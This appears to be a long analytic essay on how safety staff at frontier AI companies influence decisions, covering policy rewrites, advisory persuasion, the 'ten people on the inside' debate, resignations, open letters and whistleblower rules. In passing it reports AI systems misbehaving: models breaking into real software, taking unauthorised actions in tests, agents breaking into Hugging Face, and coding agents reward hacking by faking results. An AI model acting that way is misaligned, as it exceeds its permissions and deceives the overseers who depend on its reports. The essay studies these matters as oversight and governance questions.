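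Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote the post the critics were responding to. He acknowledged that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. But he was surprised by how few specific examples critics had given of who promised what and who had relied on it. He also pointed out that his earlier writing had discussed escape clauses and treated voluntary policies mainly as a route to regulation.

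The old policy's text partly supports him, because it had included the exception for competitors since October 2024. But the exception was in a footnote, while in the main text Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund largely accept Anthropic's reasons for the change, but they conclude that many people read the pause commitment as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

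Anthropic arguably used a power it had always had, but disappointed an expectation that its own staff had encouraged. That disappointment matters more for safety staff. Someone who joined Anthropic because of the pause commitment worked there in return for a constraint on its leaders, and could not get those years back. Recruits will also value the company's next promise less because, in Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's terms, Anthropic used up some of the trust that makes informal promises valuable.

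In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) asks people to judge each revision on its merits and not presume that change is bad. He adds that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first policy if he had expected such resistance to every change. This is a reasonable way to treat an experiment, but a commitment is supposed to hold even after the person who made it changes their mind about its merits. One critic argued that if leaders can rewrite the conditions for a pause, the only condition that counts is whether they think pausing is a good idea. A company can avoid this problem by labelling each rule as an experiment or a commitment when it first publishes the rule.

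### Would a lone pause have made anyone safer?

Anthropic's best argument is that what matters is total risk, which one company's pause may not reduce. Suppose each of three companies adds 2 percentage points to the yearly risk of a catastrophe. If one pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls from 6 points to 4. But if its customers and researchers move to the other two, and those companies speed up until each adds 3 points, the total returns to 6 and the company that paused has lost its influence over the others.

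The argument depends on how much other companies would speed up if Anthropic paused, which nobody has measured. It also leaves out how others would interpret a pause. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would credibly signal that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and might prompt governments to act, whereas a report that admits to high risk and then justifies release would not. They also think Anthropic should push harder for regulation if it believes that companies cannot solve the problem on their own.

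Williams and Freund still prefer the new policy to the alternatives, which were to keep the old commitment and fall behind, or to keep it and invoke the exception. Invoking the exception would have given Anthropic a reason to understate how much risk its own models added. Williams and Freund already doubted that the company would ever pause, so they thought it had given up less than it seemed.

Critics can point to the months Anthropic spent building stronger safeguards before Claude Opus 4, because the old rules would otherwise have forced it to delay a launch. A goal that Anthropic can miss with some embarrassment will probably lead to less of this work than a rule that can delay its main product. Mowshowitz also feared that without the commitment, Anthropic would not stay prepared to pause, or even consider pausing.

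That fear soon proved too pessimistic. Six weeks after the rewrite, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale, and that summer it paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. A company can evidently hold back without a rule requiring it. But safety staff could not have demanded either decision under the policy. Both decisions also came when the danger was already vivid, after the model had broken into real software or taken unauthorised actions during tests, whereas a rule is most useful while the danger is still only predicted.

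### Who could have blocked the changes?

| Date | Change | Who had to agree | Effect on safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | RSP 2.0 widens the exception for competitors and allows six months between evaluations | Anthropic's board, after consulting the trust | Weaker grounds for a refusal, but more time to test |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's framework adds the clause on rivals and drops persuasion | Chief executive, after advice from the SAG; the board could reverse it | Fewer risks to review, and a new argument for weaker safeguards |
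| May 2025 | RSP 2.2 excludes sophisticated insiders | Anthropic's board, after consulting the trust | A lower security standard to enforce |
| February 2026 | RSP 3.0 drops the commitment to pause | Anthropic's board, after consulting the trust | Less power to stop a model, but better access to information |
| April 2026 | RSP 3.2 lets the trust request outside reviews | Anthropic's board, after consulting the trust | A possible second opinion in a dispute |
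| August–September 2026 | OpenAI adds 30-minute alarms and vetoes over training runs | Unknown | New power to stop training |
| 2024–2026 | OpenAI disbands or divides several safety teams | Nobody outside management, as far as is known | Less continuity and fewer independent teams |

There is no public record of a director, trustee, RSO or SAG member trying to block any of these changes. Someone may have objected in private, and the published versions may be milder than the first drafts. Anthropic's RSO had to join the chief executive in proposing each amendment, so whoever held the post presumably supported the changes or chose not to resist them.

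Only Anthropic's board could have refused the February 2026 rewrite. The directors the trust had chosen did not yet form a majority, and the trust itself only had a right to be consulted. A commenter on Karnofsky's post objected that he had a financial interest in Anthropic through his wife, Daniela Amodei, its president and a director. That interest is a good reason to want approval from people with no stake in the company, though it does not make his arguments wrong. The trustees have no stake, and a rule requiring their consent to any loosening of the policy would have let them approve or reject the rewrite.

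The rewrite did add some checks. The board and the trust must both approve any case that relies heavily on competitors' risks. Mowshowitz welcomed this rule but wanted the same approval for any substantial increase in capabilities, and a veto for some technical staff. Anthropic also shares complete Risk Reports with its regular-clearance staff, who can object if the public version hides too much. It widened the channels for reporting possible breaches of the policy, and employees can now ask informally whether something might be a breach before they accuse anyone. This helps junior researchers who are unsure, but showing staff more of the company's reasoning does not replace a rule that could stop the company.

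Companies could keep the freedom to correct bad rules but make it harder to remove one just before it applies. For example, they could loosen a rule only for models whose training begins after they announce the change. Under that policy, Anthropic could still have changed its security standard in May 2025, but it would have had to meet the old standard before releasing Claude Opus 4.

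## How do safety staff persuade without authority?

Rohin Shah leads the AGI safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind, but his team cannot veto the training or release of a model. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast in December 2025 that if Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, rejects the team's advice, Pichai's decision stands. Shah thinks asking about a veto wrongly assumes that safety staff and the company are adversaries. He sees his job as giving decision-makers the information they need to decide well.

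When Shah thinks something is wrong, he tells his manager, Anca Dragan. She used to head safety and now co-leads post-training (shaping a model's behaviour after its initial training) for Gemini, the company's main model. If she agrees, she takes the matter one level higher and recommends against the launch. Each step depends on one person convincing another. Even staff with formal powers need to be persuasive, since a company can rewrite the rules that grant those powers.

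### What earlier ethics teams went through

Before frontier companies had large safety teams, many technology companies had staff who worked on "responsible AI", which included fairness, privacy and transparency. These staff worried more about biased products than about catastrophes, and few could point to a safety framework. But researchers have studied them more closely than they have studied frontier safety staff.

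*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews from late 2019 with 26 people in 19 organisations, most of them in the United States. Fourteen worked on responsible AI alone, and 11 did it as volunteers outside their official duties. Their companies usually acted only after bad press or pressure from regulators, so some staff asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news site, found out about a problem. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models it was about to deploy.

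The interviewees said it helped to have internal review boards, roles they could shape for themselves, a way to escalate concerns to management, and rewards for teaching colleagues about risks. Most hoped companies would one day require a responsible AI review before releasing a new feature.

The study is also known for recommending that companies create vetoes, an idea that came from a workshop at a machine learning conference rather than from the interviews. Thirteen groups of four to six people discussed an imaginary AI company after hearing the early findings. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to committees, investors and directors, to be able to stop work on a system that should not exist, without anyone being able to overrule them. The participants had chosen to attend a session on responsible AI, so the workshop is evidence of what committed people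 wanted, but it did not test whether a veto works.

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) studied how responsible AI staff got things done. They contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, including four machine learning workers outside responsible AI. They also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars in 2022. Many people declined to be interviewed, some because of nondisclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four interviewees refused to be recorded. The study may therefore have missed the people who risked most by talking.

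Ali and colleagues call these workers "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to build support for each change themselves. Their coworkers were mostly friendly, but product managers controlled the time and money they needed and resisted anything that might delay a launch. Companies rewarded staff for raising measures such as revenue or monthly users, while the benefits of ethics work were hard to count. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships the work depended on.

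The study builds on Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling, including a version in which a company faithfully carries out a policy that hardly affects the result. Ali and colleagues think AI ethics is especially prone to this version because the result is so hard to measure. They also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about responsible AI teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their own company. A team cannot persuade product managers who have never heard of it, though six acquaintances are too few to prove much.

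Frontier safety staff have some advantages over these earlier teams. Their companies publish safety frameworks, their chief executives talk publicly about catastrophic risk, and a test that shows a model breaking into a browser is easier to understand than a dispute over the meaning of fairness. But safety staff face the same launch deadlines, and many use the same methods of persuasion.

### Becoming an adviser whom leaders trust

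Neel Nanda leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of models, and reports to Shah. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that many busy people each decide part of what a large company does and rely on advisers, though outsiders often picture the company as a single decision-maker. Nanda thinks safety staff can achieve a lot by becoming technical advisers whom those people regard as neutral. He gives Shah as his example, and credits him with considerable influence on Google DeepMind.

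This kind of trust requires an adviser to dismiss some fears. Nanda wants his colleagues to say so when a concern is scaremongering, because leaders will then take them seriously when something is actually wrong.

Suppose 10 of every 100 planned launches have a serious flaw. One adviser objects to all 10, but also to 72 of the 90 sound launches, so only 12% of her warnings are right. A second objects to 9 of the flawed launches and 9 of the sound ones, so half of his warnings are right. A chief executive can reasonably ignore the first adviser and listen to the second, even though the first never misses a flaw.

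The second adviser may then become too cautious about objecting. If he speaks up only when he is almost certain, he might object to 5 flawed launches and 1 sound one. He would be right 83% of the time and probably have an excellent reputation, but half of the flawed launches would go ahead without his warning. An outsider who judged him by how often leaders followed his advice would miss this.

### Having evidence that nobody else has

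An adviser has most influence when the decision-maker cannot get the same information elsewhere. Evaluators often have this advantage, and a safety framework can make their findings harder to ignore. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has early-warning thresholds, set so that a model should reach them before it becomes dangerous. Nanda said that when Gemini 2.5 Pro reached one for cyberattacks, this created a lot of interest in building safeguards in advance. He calls such events "managed crises" because they create the urgency of an accident without the harm.

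Evidence has less effect when a company demands proof that safety will make or save money. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees, whom they call James, had interned at a company that made money by keeping people on its platform. His team wanted to slow some activity down to prevent harm. To convince the company, the team had to show that leaving the activity alone would lose more money than slowing it down. James never saw evidence that strong while he was there, and the company's data systems were poorly suited to finding it, so the company kept pursuing engagement by default.

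Access to executives does not solve this problem by itself. The Verge's *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything* (2025) describes a nine-person team at Anthropic that studies AI's effects on society. Its leader, Deep Ganguli, aims to find "inconvenient truths" and share them with the company's leaders and the public. The team built a tool to track how people use Claude, which helped uncover spam and explicit content. According to a summary of an episode of The Verge's podcast Decoder, members felt that executives supported them but wished their research led to more product changes that they could trace.

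Anthropic has since put the team into a new institute under Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, alongside its economists and the team that tests the limits of its models. A founder can get the team a hearing that a junior manager could not. But the institute's researchers might end up further from the engineers who would have to make the changes.

### Building tools that others are willing to use

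Nanda says the people who decide what goes into a frontier model want to know four things about a safety technique:

- **Effect.** Does it solve a problem they care about?
- **Side effects.** Does it make the model worse? A monitor for cybercrime, for example, must rarely interrupt ordinary users, which academic papers often fail to check.
- **Running cost.** Extra training examples are almost free, while running a second large model on every request is expensive.
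- **Implementation cost.** How many other teams have to change their work?

Outsiders tend to overlook how a safety technique affects other teams' code. A technique that alters a model's internal calculations may need little computing power, but it requires changes to complex code that many teams share, and those teams will worry that the changes could break something. They object much less to a separate program that reads only the model's final text.

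Shah describes the same difficulty from a more senior position. Google has to produce one set of weights for Gemini that meets perhaps a hundred requirements, including speed, languages and safety. Improving one can unexpectedly damage another, so the company can make only a few safety changes at a time. Shah believes that companies do care, but he advises people who want a change to treat them as if they were apathetic, by spelling out exactly what the company should do and why it will not harm anything else. Wiblin, who hosts the podcast, summarises Shah as saying that his team now needs people who can implement obvious improvements more than people with new ideas.

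Doing the work for decision-makers helps even more. Nanda finds that they accept finished code much more readily than a request for their engineers' time. Adding a check to a monitor that already runs for another purpose is also easier than installing a new system. Some of the staff Ali and colleagues interviewed similarly concentrated on making their automated ethics tools as easy to use as possible.

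Safety staff who design a test can gain influence over every later release. Shah said that Google DeepMind checks before any launch whether a model will do things such as help write a suicide note or incite violence, and will not launch it if the results are bad enough. The people who choose the questions and the pass mark can affect a launch without attending the meeting about it. Staff can gain this kind of authority by being useful, and it may last longer than a good relationship with an executive.

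Shah is less keen on testing for dangerous capabilities right before a launch. He said safety staff can ask for more time, but only up to a point, so requiring a test at that stage gives everyone a reason to keep it short. He prefers to test earlier models and set the threshold well below the point of danger. This assumes that abilities grow fairly smoothly. His argument fits the rushed testing of GPT-4o well, but the threshold needs a generous margin because a company can underestimate a model, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face break-in.

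### Selling safety as a better product

Kate, one of Ali and colleagues' interviewees, very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams. She learned their jargon and told them she was there to help them make a better product, because in her experience everyone can support that. Some of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees similarly pointed out that it is much cheaper to fix a problem before launch than after.

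Frontier companies offer more opportunities for this approach, because a model that ignores its developers' intentions is often a bad product. Nanda's example is monitoring a model's written reasoning to catch reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating. Customers dislike a coding agent that fakes its results, and companies could later use the same monitor to look for more dangerous behaviour. In Wiblin's summary of the interview, Nanda argues that something is probably wrong with safety work that has no path to making models more useful. He makes an exception for evaluations, which help in a different way.

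Nanda argues that companies miss many useful things because everyone is busy, so they may not do this work on their own, however useful it is. They also fix urgent problems in a hurry, he says, and the usual quick fix is to train the model on more examples of good behaviour. He thinks this often works but would not work for deception, so he wants safety staff to have a better method ready before anyone needs it.

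Arguing for safety in terms of product quality fails when customers like the dangerous behaviour. Users liked OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o, so a tester who could argue only from product quality would have lost. Constantly putting risks in commercial terms may also teach colleagues that a risk with no commercial cost is not worth discussing. Staff can avoid this by using product quality to get a tool adopted while also stating the safety reason in writing.

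### Writing the draft and finding allies

Executives seldom write long technical policies. Whoever drafts one chooses the definitions and the order of priorities, and the executives then argue over that draft instead of starting again. Holden Karnofsky had this role for version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. He is married to the company's president, and an ordinary researcher might have had more trouble getting the same draft adopted.

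Google DeepMind's framework now also covers deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. Many people once considered this danger speculative, and Nanda expects that stronger evidence will make it easier to add other theoretical risks. Agreeing on the tests and safeguards in advance means staff do not have to win the whole argument again when a model reaches the threshold.

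Leaders may accept a draft because it requires little of them. Critics called the first version of Google's framework weak, partly because it never used the word "commit". Shah defends it by arguing that it described what Google would do more accurately than Anthropic's stronger first policy described what Anthropic would do. He may be right, but a document that describes what a company already intends to do is poor evidence that its drafters changed anything. An early draft showing that leaders accepted something they had first resisted would be better evidence.

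Most safety researchers do not draft policy or advise executives. Nanda says that at Google DeepMind a few senior people deal with the rest of the organisation, and everyone else helps mainly by giving them good research and working code. Dragan is an especially useful ally for Shah because she helps run the team that shapes Gemini. She also has to deliver the model, so colleagues cannot easily dismiss her objections as coming from someone who does not understand the product.

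Safety staff can find allies among colleagues who don't share their fears. Nanda looks for colleagues who want a technique for some other reason and will help push for it. A finding also has no effect unless the people who could act on it hear about it. Dave, who worked in trust and safety at the time of Ali and colleagues' study, used to ask which person on a product team had the most influence over the others. He, the team's manager and an engineer then worked out who needed to be in the room when he presented his results.

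### Could ten people change an unsympathetic company?

The methods so far assume that leaders are willing to listen. In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris (2025) considers a rushed company whose leaders talk about AI risk but do not take the danger of misaligned models seriously, and where only about ten employees do. He argues that these employees could still reduce the risk substantially if they were thoughtful about it.

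His argument relies on the way many start-ups let staff carry out a project if they are willing to do it themselves and it bothers nobody. The ten would have little political capital, so letting them continue must always be easier for the company than firing them. Their safety measures would have to use few resources, and he sometimes imagines the ten having 3% of the company's computing power. The measures would also have to be very easy for other staff to follow, because the company would remove anything that made other people's work harder. The ten could make their own systems as complicated as they liked, provided nobody outside their team had to deal with the complexity.

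Shah objected in the comments on *Ten people on the inside* that almost every useful safety measure affects other people's work. He thought Shlegeris underestimated how complex a company's systems are and how many constraints they must meet. Another commenter agreed, adding that engineers stop working on a system as soon as it barely works, so any change needs a benefit that justifies the risk of breaking it.

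Shah then partly conceded the point. He could imagine the ten checking records of how employees had used the company's models, which would disrupt a few people but probably not many. He also thought 3% of the computing power was far too high. Ten researchers out of a thousand would start with 1%, and he would lower that to perhaps 0.3% because the company would value their work less than other research. But he did not regard this as decisive, since he believed they could do useful work even with 0.3%.

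The monitoring that OpenAI later introduced, after the Hugging Face break-in, gives a rough idea of how much work these budgets could cover. It adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it monitors. At that rate, a team with 3% of the company's computing power could monitor work that uses 15% of it (0.03 ÷ 0.2), and a team with 0.3% could monitor work that uses 1.5%. The ten could cover more by using a monitor that needs less computing power or by checking a random sample. They would still need to choose carefully what to watch, and they could easily miss the test in which something went wrong.

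Other commenters raised problems that more computing power would not solve. The company might keep information within departments, so the ten never learned about the riskiest projects. Shah replied that information flows badly in any fast-moving company with more than a thousand people unless somebody works to improve it. Commenters also said that leaders might decide that people who worry about misalignment cause trouble, and stop hiring them. If AI did most of the work, a small trusted group could run the most dangerous project without telling anyone. The company could also stop the ten from publishing evidence that its models were risky.

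Much of the disagreement is about who the ten are. Shah doubted that ten safety researchers picked at random would accomplish much, but thought a well-chosen group might. A defender of the argument accepted that some of the ten would need unusual drive and political skill. Nanda similarly advises that a few kinds of people can have a large effect at less safety-minded companies, while many others will have little. He would look for people who know how to get things done in an organisation, can think independently, and don't mind working with colleagues they disagree with on important questions.

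The argument is convincing for an indifferent company but much weaker for a hostile one. Ten people whom leaders tolerate could install a monitor or write up a worrying result. They probably could not delay a launch, because leaders would then find it easier to fire them than to put up with them.

### Can anyone check a claim of quiet influence?

Most of what outsiders know about persuasion inside frontier companies comes from the people who do the persuading. Nanda, for example, calls Shah very influential, but Shah is his manager. These accounts may be accurate, but members of a safety team that had no effect could give similar ones just as sincerely, since people like to believe that their work matters.

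In *Levers of Power in the Field of AI*, Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues (2025) sent questionnaires to twelve decision-makers in academia, government, business and civil society. Senior people tended to feel more powerful within their institutions, but people with less power reported a similar sense of personal empowerment. This suggests that feeling influential is a poor measure of actual influence, though the study was not about frontier safety staff, and twelve people in such different jobs are too few to establish a general rule.

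People can underestimate an adviser's influence. A good adviser often lets an executive take the credit, because people defend a decision more firmly when they think it was their own. The adviser may even forget which suggestions were originally hers.

A useful record would show what the product team planned to do before the adviser spoke, what she recommended, who decided, and what happened. It needs a dated copy of the plan, because without it no one can tell which recommendations changed a decision. Suppose an adviser makes 40 recommendations in a year and the company follows 30, but the product team had already planned to do 18 of those. The company followed 75% of her recommendations, but she changed its decision on only 12, or 30%.

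Claims about tools are the easiest to check because a company's code repository normally shows who wrote a monitor, when engineers accepted it, and whether someone later switched it off. Conversations leave much less of a record, so an auditor could take a random sample of launches, ask the adviser and the product manager separately what had changed and why, and compare their answers. Shah already favours outside auditors over public commitments by companies, provided the auditors have enough access and time to look at details. They could also examine his own team's influence.

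Tracking advisers' success rates could also make them timid, since the easiest way to raise the rate is to recommend only what people will accept. The record should therefore include serious concerns that an adviser decided not to press, and her reasons. She would write those down honestly only if her managers could not read them, so the auditor would have to hold that part of the record.

### How staff lose their influence

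Trust is between particular people, so a reorganisation can quickly undo it. James had three bosses during his three-month internship. He could not find out what the company had already tried, which made it hard to avoid repeating earlier projects. Shah reaches the people above him through Dragan, and if she left or changed jobs, he might have to find another way to reach them. A team can protect itself by having several members get to know the important decision-makers, and by turning agreements into tests or code that remain after a manager leaves.

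Advisers also have to ration their requests. Ayesha, another of Ali and colleagues' interviewees, needed engineers' help but could not contact them too often without damaging the relationship. This limit is tolerable when the requests are small, but in a year with many dangerous models, an adviser would have to object more often to people who were increasingly tired of hearing from her.

People who already have status find it easier to persuade others. Several people interviewed by Rakova and colleagues said that coworkers listened to their concerns because of their seniority. A data scientist who volunteered for a responsible AI team saw ethical problems but struggled to get managers to discuss them with the team. Ali and colleagues found that members of marginalised groups often felt a stronger duty to speak up and faced more hostility when they did. Many interviewees cited Timnit Gebru,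 a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 made headlines, as evidence of the danger. A company that relies on persuasion will therefore tend to hear the warnings of its best-connected staff, who may not be the first to see a problem.

Advisers can change as well. Nanda admits that keeping a very different perspective from the people around him is hard and takes active effort. Someone who spends years learning what executives will accept may gradually start to agree with them. From the outside, this would look like growing influence, because the adviser and the executives would disagree less often.

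Safety staff face the greatest personal risk when persuasion fails. Sam, who had worked at a large technology company, told Ali and colleagues that arguing loudly for slowing down was risky because the company's process had no place for it. Dave had started the AI ethics work at his company but decided to leave. He realised that if a serious problem appeared around the time of a launch, he would be the one to see it and would basically have to become a whistleblower, without protection.

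## What do collective pressure, resignation and public dissent achieve?

Safety staff who cannot persuade their employer can still act together, resign or go public. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving an organisation "exit" and complaining to it "voice". He argued that managers listen more to people who might leave. But if leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality tend to go first, and the organisation loses its best critics when it most needs them. Loyalty can keep them there long enough to complain.

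Hirschman also noticed that leaving an organisation does not protect people from some of the harms it causes. Parents who move a child to a private school still live in a society that the public schools help to shape. A researcher who leaves an AI company also remains exposed to whatever its models do. Hirschman expected people in this position to resign in protest and fight the organisation from outside, because leaving quietly would gain them little.

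In Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's terms, a chief executive who ignores one researcher's threat to resign risks only a small part of V, the value of her staff's trust, because she can hire someone else. A company cannot replace most of its staff in a week, which is why OpenAI's employees could force the board to bring back Sam Altman in November 2023 by threatening to leave. There is no public record of staff at a frontier company making a similar mass threat over a safety demand.

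In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. The contract was small by Google's standards, so it was easy to give up. Google dropped the promise in February 2025, by which time its rivals were seeking military work.

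### OpenAI withdraws its exit agreements

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported for Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused when he left that spring, and expected to lose about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth.

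Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the clause. Piper then published company documents that contained such provisions and bore his signature. On 23 May, six days after her first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it.

Public dissent has rarely changed a frontier company's rules so quickly, and the circumstances were unusually favourable. The documents settled the factual dispute. The company gave up little by dropping the clauses and did not have to delay a model. Every employee would leave one day, so even staff with no interest in safety had a reason to object. Staff who demanded that a flagship model be postponed might have good documents, but they would have none of the other advantages.

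The change spread to Anthropic, a competitor. In July 2024, Sam McCandlish, then its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had also barred criticism. He said Anthropic was removing such terms and that people who had signed them were free to raise safety concerns. Anthropic now promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy that no such clause will prevent anyone from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause exists.

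These agreements also make the earlier silence of former staff hard to interpret. Someone who left OpenAI before May 2024 and said nothing might have been content or might have been protecting their savings.

### Thirteen people ask for a right to warn

On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed under his own name.

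They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to accept four principles:

1. Companies will not use contracts or threats to employees' shares to stop criticism about risk.
2. Staff can raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
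3. Companies will support a culture of open criticism.
4. Companies will not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had just met much of the first demand. It partly met the second in October 2024 by publishing its policy on raising concerns, which includes an anonymous hotline. No frontier company is publicly committed to the fourth. That demand is the most demanding because employees would judge for themselves when internal channels had failed and could then reveal company secrets.

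The letter's main argument later appeared in law. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, protects some employees who report a serious danger even if nobody has broken a rule. The signatories probably helped make the case for these protections, but they did not start the effort. An earlier California bill already contained whistleblower protections when the state senate passed it two weeks before they published their letter.

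### More than 1,100 employees ask for a slower pace

The letter of 28 July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, had far more support. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for "deliberately pacing" automated AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). By September the letter had more than 1,300 signatories (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*).

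The letter addressed the government, so the signatories did not have to confront their employers. This made signing easier, and safer for junior staff once their own leaders had signed. It also reduced the pressure on the companies, because a chief executive can agree that governments should help everyone slow down and still train the next model on schedule. On 8 September, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August, a month after the letter, it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

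The letter gave executives the term "pacing". OpenAI used the word in the title of its August announcement about Astra. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called his own plan "pacing the frontier" and linked the phrase to the letter's website. This is good evidence that he had the letter in mind, but it does not show that the letter changed his policy.

### Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic

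On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He wrote that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". In his view, OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but raced anyway because they trusted no rival to be as responsible. He thought both companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of the race, and that private companies should not be making these decisions alone. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he did not call either company's safety work fake.

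Coxon worked on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns general abilities from vast amounts of data. He was not on the safety staff, so his resignation is not a case of leaders overruling a safety finding. He told Axios, in *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that the race would force it to cut corners. He was warning about the company's direction, which Anthropic's internal channels for reporting breaches do not cover.

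His job also affects what his departure could achieve. Pretraining researchers may have more power than safety researchers to slow a company by leaving, because its next model will be late if enough of them resign. If safety researchers resign in protest, the company can train that model just as fast, with fewer critics. Safety researchers are better placed, though, to say what is wrong with a particular model. He had been a pretraining researcher at Anthropic for four months and could not slow the company much by himself.

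Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reports that some critics suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations. Coxon is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but the slowdown he wants would probably reduce their value.

### Colleagues who stayed agree with him

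Several Anthropic researchers supported Coxon publicly and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another oversight team, said the most senior employees tended to be the most worried. A third researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

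The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counted 169 million views of Coxon's first post by 13 September. Lichtenberg gives 6.1 million for Jan Leike's criticism of OpenAI when he resigned in May 2024, and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a similar warning. paddo thinks Coxon's post drew more attention because colleagues with inside knowledge confirmed the claim in their replies.

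paddo also passes on Zvi Mowshowitz's description of the episode as a preference cascade, in which people reveal a private opinion once they see others do so. As an invented example, suppose that ten researchers hold the same worry. The first will speak regardless, the second if one person already has, the third if two have, and so on. All ten will speak. If the second researcher instead waits for two others, only the first will ever speak, although the group's opinions are the same. A lone resignation may therefore come from a company full of people who agree.

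Lichtenberg suggests the attention came partly because public opinion had turned against data centres, so more people were ready to listen to a warning about AI. He also warns that a claim can seem more plausible just because people keep repeating it. The number of views is therefore no evidence about the risk. The replies are evidence of what some informed staff believe, but Hubinger's 10% is only a personal estimate.

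### Did the resignation change Anthropic's policy?

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that the industry must slow the rate at which it improves AI models. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
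3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the evaluators may publish their findings without the company's editorial control. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but thought the details needed work. According to paddo, Amodei told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

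The order of events is weak evidence that Coxon deserves credit for all this. For example, Sharma resigned with a warning in February 2026 and Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause later that month, but nobody concludes that his warning made the company loosen its rules.

Amodei also said he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Both developments preceded the resignation, as did the July letter. In June, Amodei had already complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions were moving too slowly for AI. Two days before Coxon's posts, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also called for voluntary steps to slow down and for binding rules. A company would also struggle to devise a plan for permanent outside access in four days, given the legal and security problems involved.

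The resignation could still have affected the timing or strength of the announcement. Suppose there was a 70% chance that Amodei would have made a similar call that month without Coxon's resignation, and a 90% chance with it. On those invented figures, the probability that the resignation made the difference is (0.9 − 0.7) ÷ 0.9, or about 22%. A draft of the essay dated before 8 September would help to settle the matter, but Anthropic has not published one.

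Amodei's plan also differs from what Coxon wanted. Coxon suggested that a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities might be needed, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. paddo concludes that the two men agree on the problem but not the remedy. That seems right, but paddo goes too far in saying that Amodei's agreement changed nothing. Permanent evaluators can watch training as it happens, unlike the researchers who had six days to examine the Hugging Face break-in, and an employee with a concern could tell them without resigning.

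However, the evaluators cannot stop anything, and the steps that would slow the industry depend on other companies and governments. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported within days that the leaders would find it harder to put their agreement into practice. Politicians also reacted quickly. Senator Ted Cruz called Coxon's warning "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders promoted a bill he had already been drafting to pause AI development.

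### Which reports do the rules protect?

Public dissent is risky, so companies and governments have created safer ways to raise concerns. At Anthropic, staff can report a suspected breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy under their own name or anonymously. They can choose who receives the report, and the options must include at least one executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company promises to investigate promptly, record what it finds and protect the person who reported from retaliation.

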